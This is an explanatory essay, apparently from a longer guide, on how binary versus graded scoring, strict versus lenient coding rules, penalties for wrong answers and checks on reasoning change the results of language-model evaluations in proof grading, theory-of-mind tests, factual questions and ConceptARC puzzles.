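Researchers once argued about this when discussing emergent abilities, skills that seemed absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. Older GPT-3 models seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly when only an exactly right answer counted. When the researchers scored the same kind of answers by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement was smooth.

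Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the term "emergent abilities", replied that people often care about exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that on some tests, models stayed at chance level until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain point, and that the same pattern appeared with continuous measures. A jump in a pass rate may therefore reflect a real change in ability or may come from the cut-off between the two labels. Checking graded scores for the same texts is a good way to find out which.

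### Choosing the best of several proofs

Replacing graded scores with two labels erases the order of texts within each label, which matters most when someone has to pick one text out of many. Ma and colleagues tested this with 29 competition problems from 2025. OpenAI's o3, an older model, wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and human experts marked all 464 from 0 to 7. Automatic evaluators then each picked one proof per problem, and the researchers averaged the human marks of the chosen proofs.

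| How the proof was chosen | Mean human mark |
|---|---|
| Binary evaluator | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader, which marks from 0 to 7 | 4.14 |
| The human marks themselves | 4.62 |

The last row shows the ceiling, which is the result of always choosing the best available proof. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary evaluator and that ceiling.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to ties. Suppose 4 of the 16 proofs are good, one worth 7 and three worth 5. A perfect binary evaluator with a threshold of 5 passes all four and must choose among them at random, which averages 5.5, while a perfect graded evaluator gets 7. Ties also matter when every proof fails. If four proofs score 3 and the other twelve score 0, a random choice averages 0.75, while the graded evaluator gets 3. At least 10 of the 29 problems in the experiment had no perfect proof, since the ceiling could not otherwise have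 been as low as 4.62.

However, ProofGrader and the two binary evaluators differed in more than their scales. ProofGrader takes the median of five runs of o3, each with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The binary evaluators were also built on o3, but only one had a reference solution, and neither had a marking scheme or, apparently, multiple runs.

The marking scheme makes a large difference by itself. On the 435 ProofBench proofs, a single run of o3 with only a reference solution missed the expert mark by 1.33 points on average, and adding the marking scheme reduced this to 0.96. Taking the median of five runs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.93. In the selection experiment, Ma and colleagues also tried graded evaluators without a marking scheme, and report that the binary evaluators did much worse than the graded ones. The scale therefore probably explains part of the 1.66-point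 gap, but not all of it.

In one of their cases, the experts and the graded evaluator both gave a proof 6 points, but the binary evaluator rejected it because of one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. A threshold of 6 would have passed this proof, so o3 apparently applied a stricter standard when choosing between two labels. The researchers hadn't defined that standard in points.

*The Open Proof Corpus* reports a different result from a similar experiment. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and then chose among them. Labelling each proof correct or incorrect raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, as did marking each from 0 to 7, and with both methods the gains levelled off after about five candidates. Comparing proofs in pairs kept improving the results as candidates were added, and the best pairwise method raised the share to 47%.

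The different outcome measures probably explain much of the disagreement about scales. The outcome in the corpus is the number of chosen proofs that are correct, so choosing a proof scored 3 over one scored 0 gains nothing, and neither does choosing a 7 over a 5 that the judges accept. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the same choices gain 3 and 2 points.

The evaluators also differed in skill, and a finer scale doesn't help much when an evaluator can't use it accurately. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, o4-mini's scores differed from the ProofBench marks by 1.37 points on average and were usually too high.

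The experiments also gave conflicting results on pairwise comparison, which did worse than ProofGrader in the tests by Ma and colleagues. A good marking scheme may make comparisons unnecessary. Scoring proofs with one also takes less work than comparing every pair, which requires 120 comparisons for 16 proofs.

### The case for two labels

One argument for binary coding is that a proof is either valid or not, which is true of formal proofs. A prose proof always leaves something out, and the judges' rules set how much it may omit, so "correct" usually means "good enough by these rules". A similar argument in psychology is that scores can be split in two because there are two natural groups. MacCallum and colleagues reply that researchers who believe in such groups should test for them.

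For proofs, the simplest way to check how much the choice of threshold matters is to look at how the marks are distributed. Ma and colleagues describe four natural bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* also uses four ratings, worth 0, 1, 6 and 7 points, although its human graders could give any whole number. To reduce noise in a test of automatic graders, it merged the marks of 1,000 solutions into these four labels. If all proofs fell on those four values, every threshold from 2 to 6 would produce the same labels, and the choice would hardly matter. Explanations are less likely to divide so neatly. The answer about Anna's keys, for example, would fall somewhere in the middle.

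Two labels are also easy to interpret. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note on clinical research, accepts that grouping can help to present data in tables but warns that this simplicity has drawbacks. A reader understands "64% correct" at once, while a mean of 3.5 could describe model A or a model that gets 3s and 4s. But the percentage is clear only if the reader knows the threshold.

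*QEDBench*, a set of university-level proof problems, instead uses a graded scale. Experts give each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. The researchers chose this scale to separate fundamental logical failures (0.25) from oversights in the exposition (0.9), since a single "incorrect" label could cover both. They report both the mean score and the share of proofs that score at least 0.9.

The mean score and the pass rate are more informative together. GPT-5 Pro had a mean of 0.84 and a pass rate of 76.8%. Passing proofs score between 0.9 and 1, so the failing ones must have averaged roughly 0.3 to 0.65. Many of them evidently contained useful work, which can't be seen from the pass rate alone.

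A weakness of the mean is that it depends on the number assigned to each level. A mostly wrong proof with some relevant results gets 1 of 7 points, or 0.14, under the four-rating guideline, and might get 0.25 in *QEDBench*. Changing that number would change the mean but not the pass rate.

Saving time is a weaker argument for binary coding than it seems, because most of the work is reading the proof, which coders have to do with either scale. Binary coders don't need a marking scheme for every problem, and under some rules they can stop at the first fatal error. The corpus's 13 judges labelled about 5,000 proofs in four weeks, while *QEDBench*'s 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, or around 45 minutes per proof. However, the *QEDBench* proofs were more advanced, and its experts also marked where the errors were, so the scale is only one possible reason for the difference.

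A study may also need more texts if it uses two labels instead of graded scores. In one of Cohen's examples, a study needs 84 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but 133 if the scores are split into two groups at the mean. Under his assumptions, binary coding saves time only if labelling a text takes less than 63% as long as grading it.

Splitting graded scores into two labels can strengthen a correlation by chance. In a simulation by MacCallum and colleagues, with a true correlation of 0.30 and samples of 50, the correlation rose after the split in 2,430 of 10,000 samples. Some researchers defend the split as cautious, because a relationship that survives the loss of information must be strong, but that defense fails when a researcher runs the analysis both ways and reports the stronger result.

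The last argument for two labels is that many decisions are yes or no. A journal accepts a proof or rejects it, and a programmer applies a fix or doesn't. But different users need different thresholds, and they can apply their own if they have the graded scores.

Either kind of score can be useful for training a model, depending on the task. The corpus's researchers used binary human labels to train a small model to judge proofs, and its accuracy rose from about 71% to 84%. Labels suited that task because the model only had to produce a label. Ma and colleagues report that another team used ProofGrader's marking method to train QED-Nano, a small model that writes proofs. Marks seem better suited to that task because a weak model's early proofs might all be incorrect, and identical labels would not show which were closer to being right.

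### Keeping the marks and reporting several thresholds

Researchers can keep most of the advantages of both graded marks and binary labels by collecting marks and converting them to labels only when they report results. If they collect only labels, they can't recover the marks later. Publishing the number of texts at each mark takes one line per model and lets readers calculate the accuracy at any threshold.

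The researchers should still choose a main threshold before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one at which their preferred model scores highest. They can then report accuracy at one or two other thresholds. The choice of threshold is not a serious concern if the ranking stays the same, but readers need to know if it changes, as it does for models A and B between t = 4 and t = 5.

Disagreements between coders need more care under this plan. Ma and colleagues found that experts' marks were within one point of each other for 87.5% of the proofs that two of them graded, and they flagged only larger gaps for discussion. That is sensible for a mean, but a 5 and a 6 produce opposite labels at t = 6. Coders should discuss any pair of marks that falls on both sides of a reported threshold, even if the marks are only one point apart. (Merging marks into two labels also changes kappa.)

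Accuracy calculated from marks may also differ from accuracy based on labels that coders choose directly, as o3's rejection of the 6-point proof suggests. Researchers could compare the two kinds of study by having separate groups of coders mark and label the same texts. Having one coder do both may not work as well, because the first judgment can affect the second. When Ma and colleagues had o3 give a verdict and list errors before marking, its average marking error rose from 0.96 to 1.07 points, although the same procedure reduced o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.25.

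## How strict and lenient rules change scores for free-text answers

Coders who choose labels directly apply a threshold set in words rather than points. Their codebook states how complete an answer must be and whether a hedged answer can still count as correct. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is useful for studying these choices because the researchers scored some of the same answers by several rules, then ran new tests to find out what the scores meant. The models they tested in 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, are now far out of date, but the method is still useful.

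Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. One of the study's five tests used stories like the one about Anna's keys. The others covered irony, hints, faux pas (remarks that offend someone by accident) and "strange stories", in which a character says or does something puzzling and the reader has to explain why. Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a new chat with no memory of the others, so the researchers treated the sessions as 15 independent participants. For comparison, 250 people answered the same questions in writing, about 50 per test.

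Nearly all the people and models passed the stories like Anna's. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and LLaMA2 did worse. On faux pas, however, LLaMA2 scored higher than the human participants, GPT-4 scored well below them, and GPT-3.5 failed almost every story.

### Hints without a second chance

In one story from the hinting task, Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and tells John that they are a nuisance. The participant has to say what she really means. In the original test, a good first answer earns 2 points. If the first answer falls short, the tester adds a clearer hint, and a good second answer earns 1 point.

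Strachan and colleagues removed the second hint and scored the first answer 1 or 0. A correct answer had to identify both what the remark meant and what the speaker wanted the other person to do. They say this makes their estimates more conservative than those of earlier studies. Someone who understands seven of ten remarks at once, two more after a second hint and one not at all would get 16 of 20 points (80%) in the original test and 70% in theirs. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly, even though both use the same test name and stories.

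Klein, Springfield and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring mentalizing*, compared a lenient and a strict rule on the same people's answers. Under the original, lenient rule, any answer saying that Patsy would like help with her suitcases earns full credit. The stricter rule also requires the answer to say that she wants John to carry them. The stricter rule lowered average scores for people with schizophrenia and for healthy controls, and fewer people got full marks. It also separated patients in the early stages of psychosis from controls more clearly.

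The stricter rule was better in some ways, but its scores were less consistent when people repeated the test. Among 375 patients with long-term illness who took the test twice, the correlation between their two scores was 0.71 under the original rule and 0.60 under the stricter one. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because testers applied the stricter rule on the spot, while other raters applied the original one later from written records.

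### Three ways to score a faux pas

Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Four questions follow. The first asks whether anyone said something they should not have said, and the second asks what it was. The third checks a detail of the story. The fourth asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is "no".

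The original rule requires all four answers to be right. In their main analysis, Strachan and colleagues scored only the fourth answer, because it concerns what the speaker knew, and they accepted it only if it committed to "no". The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) also gives results for the original rule. The table shows the estimated difference between each model and the human participants in the share of stories passed.

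| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth question only | −0.40 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| All four questions | −0.27 | −0.67 | +0.13 |

(The main paper labels its figures Z, but a true Z of 0.40 would be nowhere near significant, so they appear to be estimated differences like the supplement's.)

GPT-4's scores were closer to people's under the stricter original rule because the human scores fell while GPT-4's hardly changed. A sizeable minority of people had treated the first question as a moral one and excused the speaker, as in "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". The original rule counts this answer as incorrect, although it contains the insight that the test is meant to detect. A stricter rule can therefore make a measurement worse if it adds a requirement that has little to do with the ability being tested.

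The two rows may not cover the same stories. The main figures are all multiples of 1/10 and the supplement's are rounded multiples of 1/15, which suggests that the supplement added the study's five new stories to the ten original ones. The added stories probably don't explain the narrower gaps. People did slightly better on them and GPT-3.5 did worse, so including them should have widened the gap between people and GPT-3.5.

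The third rule was more lenient. It accepted answers that mentioned the right explanation as a possibility without endorsing it, such as an answer that the speaker might or might not have remembered. The researchers rescored only the models' answers this way, and the scores barely rose. Most of the rejected answers evidently didn't mention the right explanation even as a possibility, and just said that the story didn't settle the matter.

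One item needed an exception under any rule. Alice has won a competition and tells Emma, who hasn't heard the result, that she is sorry about Emma's story. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. She didn't when she spoke, but she may have a moment later, so coders also accepted answers based on this later realisation. Excluding the item did not change the overall results.

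### What the coders agreed on

The coders agreed closely, so careless coding doesn't explain these differences. Five experimenters each labelled all the sessions of one test and 20% of the sessions of another. Their initial agreement on the shared answers was over 95%. It was lowest for answers by people and GPT-3.5 on the strange stories, but still over 88%. The group then reviewed the disputed answers and any that a coder had flagged as unclear or unusual.

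The paper gives no kappa, and on some of the tests a very high proportion of answers were correct. Even perfect agreement could not show which faux pas rule to use, because coders could agree just as well under a rule that scored "it is unclear whether Lisa knew" as 1.

The coders were more forgiving about wording. When asked on the irony test whether a speaker believed a remark, both GPT models sometimes gave contradictory answers that began "Yes, they did not believe that". Coders ignored the "yes" and judged whether the explanation showed that the model had recognised the irony. The researchers reasoned that such slips were rare, the answers were still understandable, and the study was not about fluency. If the coders had scored by the first word, the same answers would have been marked incorrect.

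LLaMA2 also sometimes repeated a question instead of answering it. The researchers generated new replies in these cases rather than scoring the originals as incorrect. This rule is lenient, because a user who got such a reply would count it as a failure. It can't have raised the 70B model's scores much, though, since that model rarely repeated questions.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

Most of the GPT models' errors on the fourth question were responses saying that the story didn't give enough information to be sure. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. Both kinds of response received a 0, so the score alone could suggest that GPT-4 often misunderstood the stories.

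Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's errors. It might fail to infer what the speaker knew, produce several possible explanations without ranking them, or identify the most likely explanation but not commit to it. To tell these apart, they reworded the question to ask whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then gave the right answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%.

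The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but had been too cautious. That seems right judging by the label alone, since rewording the question slightly turned its failures into successes. But many of the new successes came with poor explanations. The most common kind was circular, for example that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she commented without realising that Jill had just bought them. The reworded question also has the same right answer for every story, so a model that always chose "didn't know" would get full marks.

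### Why LLaMA2's high score was also misleading

The original fourth question has the same weakness. The Autism Research Centre's instructions for the children's version of the test describe ten faux pas stories mixed with ten control stories that contain no faux pas. Strachan and colleagues used only stories with a faux pas, so "no" was always the right answer, and LLaMA2 got a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions.

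They checked for this bias by writing three versions of six new stories. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, and he meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. She says one of three things:

- She remembers an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there, which suggests that she doesn't recognise Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which gives no clue.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does recognise him.

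People and both GPT models changed their answers in the expected direction across all three versions. LLaMA2 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral remark, but its answers did not clearly differ between the neutral remark and the one implying knowledge. It also answered that someone had said something offensive in every story, including those with harmless remarks such as the question about the bar.

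The researchers needed stories with different correct answers to expose this, because a stricter reading of LLaMA2's original answers would not have done so. LLaMA2 tended to report an offence, which was the right answer to the first question, and to favour "didn't know", which was the right answer to the fourth, so it kept its lead even when all four answers had to be right.

### When a stricter rule changes a comparison

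Call an answer borderline if a lenient rule accepts it and a stricter version of the same rule rejects it. Let c be the share of a group's answers that both rules accept, and b the share that are borderline. The group scores c under the strict rule and c + b under the lenient one. For two groups,

strict gap = c₁ − c₂

lenient gap = (c₁ − c₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

Moving to the strict rule lowers each group's score by its own b, or leaves it unchanged if b is zero. The gap changes only if the groups have different shares of borderline answers. If two models score 60% and 30% under the lenient rule and each has 10% borderline answers, the strict scores are 50% and 20%, and the gap is still 30 points. (The ratio does change, so a claim that one model is "twice as good" would become "two and a half times as good".)

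On the faux pas test, people often passed the fourth question but failed the first. The models rarely did, so requiring all four answers to be correct lowered only the human score. By contrast, counting partial answers as incorrect on the strange stories would lower LLaMA2's score the most. Coders gave 2 points for a full explanation in terms of what the characters think, and 1 point for a partial answer that explained events without this. Partial answers were rare, but LLaMA2 gave more of them than people or the other models did.

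Borderline answers can also depend on the story. In the test with three versions, the researchers recorded "unsure" as a separate answer, so it is easy to calculate how much counting it as incorrect lowers the score.

| What the remark suggests | People who were unsure | GPT-4 answers that were unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker didn't know | 11 of 303 (4%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Nothing either way | 28 of 303 (9%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
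| The speaker knew | 0 of 298 (0%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

Rejecting these answers instead of accepting them would change GPT-4's score relative to people's by 3 points in the first version and by 19 in the last. Rejecting them would be hard to defend in the neutral version, because "unsure" is arguably the best answer when Amanda has only asked about the bar.

A strict rule can also reverse a ranking, as the higher threshold did for the proofs of models A and B. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list and assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. Their main rule counts an output as wrong if the probabilities don't add up to 1, even if the choice is correct. In one condition, the models had to pick the best of eight pairs, each with an answer and a reason. Jev scored 83.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 84.3%. When the researchers scored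 only the choices, Jev rose to 87.0%, because eight of its 216 outputs had correct choices but invalid probabilities. GPT-3.5 had no invalid outputs and stayed at 84.3%. The change of order came entirely from the rule, though gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

A programmer whose software rejects faulty probabilities has good reason to count those eight outputs as failures, but someone studying whether Jev understands social situations does not.

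### Counting "I cannot tell" as incorrect

Strachan and colleagues rejected the answer "it is unclear" because most readers take it for granted that Lisa didn't know about the curtains, and understanding people in ordinary life means drawing such conclusions without proof. The opposing argument is that giving caution and error the same label encourages the wrong behaviour.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that binary grading helps to keep confident falsehoods common, because it rewards guessing and developers choose and tune models partly by their scores. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below a fair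 answer containing invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and also concludes that under binary grading the best strategy is never to abstain.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that an answer should require. The expected score from guessing is

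p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a test with 4,326 short factual questions.

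| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Under binary coding, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini. If each error subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower under binary coding in the first test because it followed a different policy about when to answer. Asking GPT-4 which explanation was more likely had a similar effect on the faux pas test.

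The scoring rule can also determine whether a safety measure looks worthwhile. The researchers had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the scoring rule deducted one point for each error, the same measure raised all four scores.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training experiments that rewarded models for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

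There are some good objections to the proposal. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure a model must be, so a test with an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use. They also accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...", which are common in free text. A penalty of 3 or 9 points per error also put all four models below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

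The argument about incentives is also weaker for a study such as Strachan and colleagues', which tested finished models and was not a leaderboard that developers competed on. A penalty for errors would not have given GPT-4 a high faux pas score, since an abstention still scores lower than a correct answer. But a one-point penalty would at least have distinguished GPT-4 from a model that misread the stories, because "it is unclear" would get 0 and "yes, she knew" would get −1.

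### Keeping "not established" and "uncertain" as labels

Coders can also record doubtful answers under their own labels and decide later how to score them. Chung and colleagues did this when three postgraduate annotators checked written reasons for answers to theory-of-mind questions. For each reason, an annotator chose one of four labels:

- supported by the story
- contradicted by the story
- not established by the story
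- uncertain.

"Not established" is a judgment about the story, while "uncertain" describes the annotator's doubt. A separate question was whether the reason, if true, would support the answer given with it.

The coding was still reliable with the two extra labels. Two annotators chose the same label out of four for 85.6% of 374 reasons (kappa 0.77). They agreed on 95.2% of the judgments about whether the reason supported its answer (kappa 0.83).

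Annotators answering the questions could pick one option or say that several fit, that none did, or that they were unsure. Three people judged each of 249 questions. For 219 of them, a majority chose the same answer, and it always matched the official one. The other 30 had no majority for a single answer. Jev had answered all 249 correctly in an earlier run, so they were probably easier than average, and an ordinary set might contain a larger share without a clear human answer.

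Chung and colleagues used these labels only for the human judgments and scored the models' answers as right or wrong, but the distinction would work well for free text too. GPT-4's "it is unclear from the story" is a claim that the story doesn't establish something. That claim is correct when Amanda asks about the bar and, by most readers' judgment, incorrect when Lisa insults the curtains. A codebook could give these answers their own label and specify for each story whether the label counts as correct.

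A graded score works less well than a separate label because "not established" isn't halfway between "she knew" and "she didn't know". Half a point for every such answer would be too generous in the curtains example and too harsh in the bar example. With a separate label, researchers can report the share of these answers for each group and calculate scores with and without them. If researchers had reported GPT-4's faux pas answers this way from the start, readers would have seen that it almost never stated that the speaker knew.

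## Requiring correct reasoning as well as a correct answer

GPT-4 answered the reworded faux pas question correctly every time, but it would have scored lower if each answer had also needed a sound explanation.

When a response gives an answer and a reason, each can be right or wrong, so there are four combinations. The table shows all four for the question of where Anna will look for the keys that Ben moved from the drawer to the shelf.

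| | Right reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "The drawer. She didn't see Ben move them." | "The drawer. Ben will have put them back." |
| Wrong answer | "She didn't see Ben move them, so the shelf." | "The shelf. She watched Ben move them." |

Scoring only answers counts both responses in the top row as successes, including the one that invents an action by Ben, while scoring only reasoning counts both in the left column, including the one that names the wrong place. If both the answer and the reasoning must be correct, only the top-left response succeeds.

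Separate accuracy figures for answers and reasoning don't show how many responses get both right. If 80% of a model's answers and 70% of its reasoning texts are right, the share with both right could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If it is 60%, then 20% of responses have a right answer with wrong reasoning, 10% have right reasoning with a wrong answer, and 10% are wrong in both parts. Researchers can only find the actual share by scoring both parts of each response and counting the responses with both right.

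### Right answers with invalid proofs

*MathArena* is a benchmark built from newly released mathematics competitions, and most of its problems have a final answer that a program can check. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, researchers took 112 of these problems and asked models for a full proof as well as the answer. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer and reran a model if its answer was wrong. Judges then coded the proofs by the corpus's usual rules.

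Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, all now old models, had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

The paper estimates that 59.5% of all o3's attempts had both a right answer and a valid proof, which is how the researchers define their stricter measure. This is not a share of o3's right answers. *MathArena* (2025) gives o3 a final-answer accuracy of 87.6%, so also requiring a valid proof lowers its score by 28.1 percentage points, consistent with the reported "almost 30%". If the 59.5% were a share of right answers, the drop would be about 35 points.

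| | Right answer | Right answer and valid proof | Valid proofs among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 59.5% | About 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | About 78% | About 91% |

So o3 is slightly ahead when only the answer counts and almost 20 points behind when the proof counts too. The table is approximate because the first column covers all 143 of the benchmark's final-answer problems, and the models may have run with different settings, which can change scores a lot. On the same benchmark, o4-mini scored 87.4% with high reasoning effort and 78.7% with medium.

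Keeping only right answers saves judges a lot of reading, but rerunning a model until it gets the right answer can distort the estimate of how often both answer and proof are correct. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and a hard problem that took five tries contributes one right answer, just like an easy one. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model always answers them correctly and gives valid proofs 90% of the time. On the hard half, it gets the answer right half the time, and half of those right answers have valid proofs. A single attempt at each problem would produce a right answer with a valid proof 57.5% of the time. A researcher who collected one right answer per problem would find that 70% had valid proofs. Multiplying this by the model's 75% accuracy on answers would give an estimate of only 52.5%.

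The judges also never saw a solution with a wrong final answer, so the comparison can't show how often good reasoning led to a wrong answer. A strictly valid proof can't end in a wrong answer, but the corpus's rules allow small computational errors, which can change the final number.

Proofs that leave out heavy algebra also fail under the rules, so o3 may have lost some points for steps it didn't show rather than steps it got wrong.

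### Stated rules for abstract puzzles

A ConceptARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after the same change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has 480 of these puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the new grid and the rule behind it. A program can check the grid, which has to match the solution in every cell. People had to read the rules, and they sorted them into three categories:

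- correct-intended, for a rule that captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind
- correct-unintended, for a rule that works on the examples but misses that idea
- incorrect, for a rule that doesn't work on the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. One person wrote, in effect, "select the colour in the middle", which is correct-intended. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. It could sort them because the text version of the puzzle replaces colours with numbers from 0 to 9. The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily, but Claude's rule fits every example and gave the right output, so it is correct-unintended. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, but o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects. This rule is incorrect because it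 fails on the examples.

One researcher labelled each rule, another reviewed the label, and the group discussed any they weren't sure of. In a separate check of agreement, four annotators independently labelled 192 rules, with one from each of the three models and one from a human participant for each of 48 puzzles. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a mean kappa of 0.70. This agreement is fairly good for a judgment about what a puzzle's designers intended.

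Given the puzzles as text, o3 produced the correct grid 75.6% of the time, compared with 73% for people, who saw the puzzles as images. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, while people did so for about 7% of theirs.

### Turning three categories into two

Researchers who report a single accuracy figure have to decide whether to count unintended rules as correct. The percentages in the paper's appendix are detailed enough to calculate how many of o3's puzzles fell into each category.

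| o3, puzzles as text | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grid | 264 | 76 | 23 | 0 |
| Wrong grid | 11 | 61 | 42 | 3 |

The four combinations of answer and reasoning then depend on which rules count as right. Here the three unclassified rules count as wrong.

| Rules that count as right | Both right | Only the grid right | Only the rule right | Both wrong |
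|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended only | 264 (55%) | 99 (21%) | 11 (2%) | 106 (22%) |
| Intended and unintended | 340 (71%) | 23 (5%) | 72 (15%) | 45 (9%) |

o3 found the intended rule 57% of the time, so by that measure it was worse at finding rules than at producing grids. If unintended rules also count, its rule score rises to 86% and it looks better at rules than at grids.

Scoring the rules instead of the grids also changes how the models compare. Claude got 55.0% of the grids right, about 21 points behind o3, but it gave the intended rule for 276 puzzles, compared with 275 for o3. Gemini got 60.4% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for only 221 puzzles.

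Some of Claude's grids were wrong only in format, such as having brackets around the rows. Accepting other formats raises its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%, and from 60.2% to 72.5% in a run where it couldn't write and run Python code. A wrong answer with correct reasoning may therefore be a failure to follow formatting instructions.

When the models saw the puzzles as images, their grids were much worse than their rules.

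| Puzzles as images | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid for 94 of the 480 image puzzles, compared with 11 when the puzzles were text. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scoring only the grids would therefore underestimate how often the models understood the image puzzles. It would also overestimate how often o3 found the intended rule in the text puzzles.

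### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

More than one rule can always fit a few examples. If a model receives grids of numbers and finds a numerical pattern that fits every example, it has arguably done what the prompt asked. People might use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours.

Beger and colleagues accept much of this. They use the "unintended" category to record that a rule differs from the abstraction the designers intended, not that it is incorrect. They also concede that nobody has tested people on the number grids. They dispute the inference, which others have drawn from high scores on these grids, that models reason with humanlike concepts. An unintended rule is good evidence against that inference even if the rule is valid.

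o3's results suggest that the mismatch also matters in practice. o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule (264 of 275), but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one (76 of 137). Errors in applying the rules can't explain much of this difference, because o3's grids matched its stated rules in 98% of the text puzzles that the researchers could assess.

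This standard is somewhat circular, since the official solutions come from the intended rules. If another rule fits all the examples, a grid that follows it is wrong only by the designers' standard. But that standard isn't arbitrary, because the puzzles are built on the assumption that a simple description in terms of objects, numbers and basic shapes is better than a complicated one. "The second smallest of the rarest values" is a needlessly complicated way to describe the middle of a row.

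Unintended rules should count as correct in a study of whether models can find a pattern that fits the data, but not in a study of whether they use the same concepts as people.

### Rules that coders could not classify

All of o3's correct grids for the text puzzles came with a rule that the researchers could classify. People wrote their rules less carefully, and about 19% of the rules behind their correct grids were unclear, irrelevant or otherwise impossible to classify. A study that reports only two labels still needs to assign one of them to these rules.

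People got 73% of the grids right. Of those grids, 74.0% came with the intended rule, 3.2% with an unintended one, 4.1% with an incorrect one and 18.8% with an unclassifiable one. If the unclassifiable rules count as incorrect, people got both the right grid and the intended rule on 0.73 × 74.0%, or 54%, of all puzzles. If those rules count as correct, the figure is 0.73 × 92.8%, or 68%. Excluding them, 91.1% of the remaining rules are intended, which gives 67%.

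| Unclear rules | People, intended only | o3, intended only | People, unintended also counted | o3, unintended also counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as incorrect | 54% | 55% | 56% | 71% |
| Excluded | 67% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| Counted as correct | 68% | 55% | 70% | 71% |

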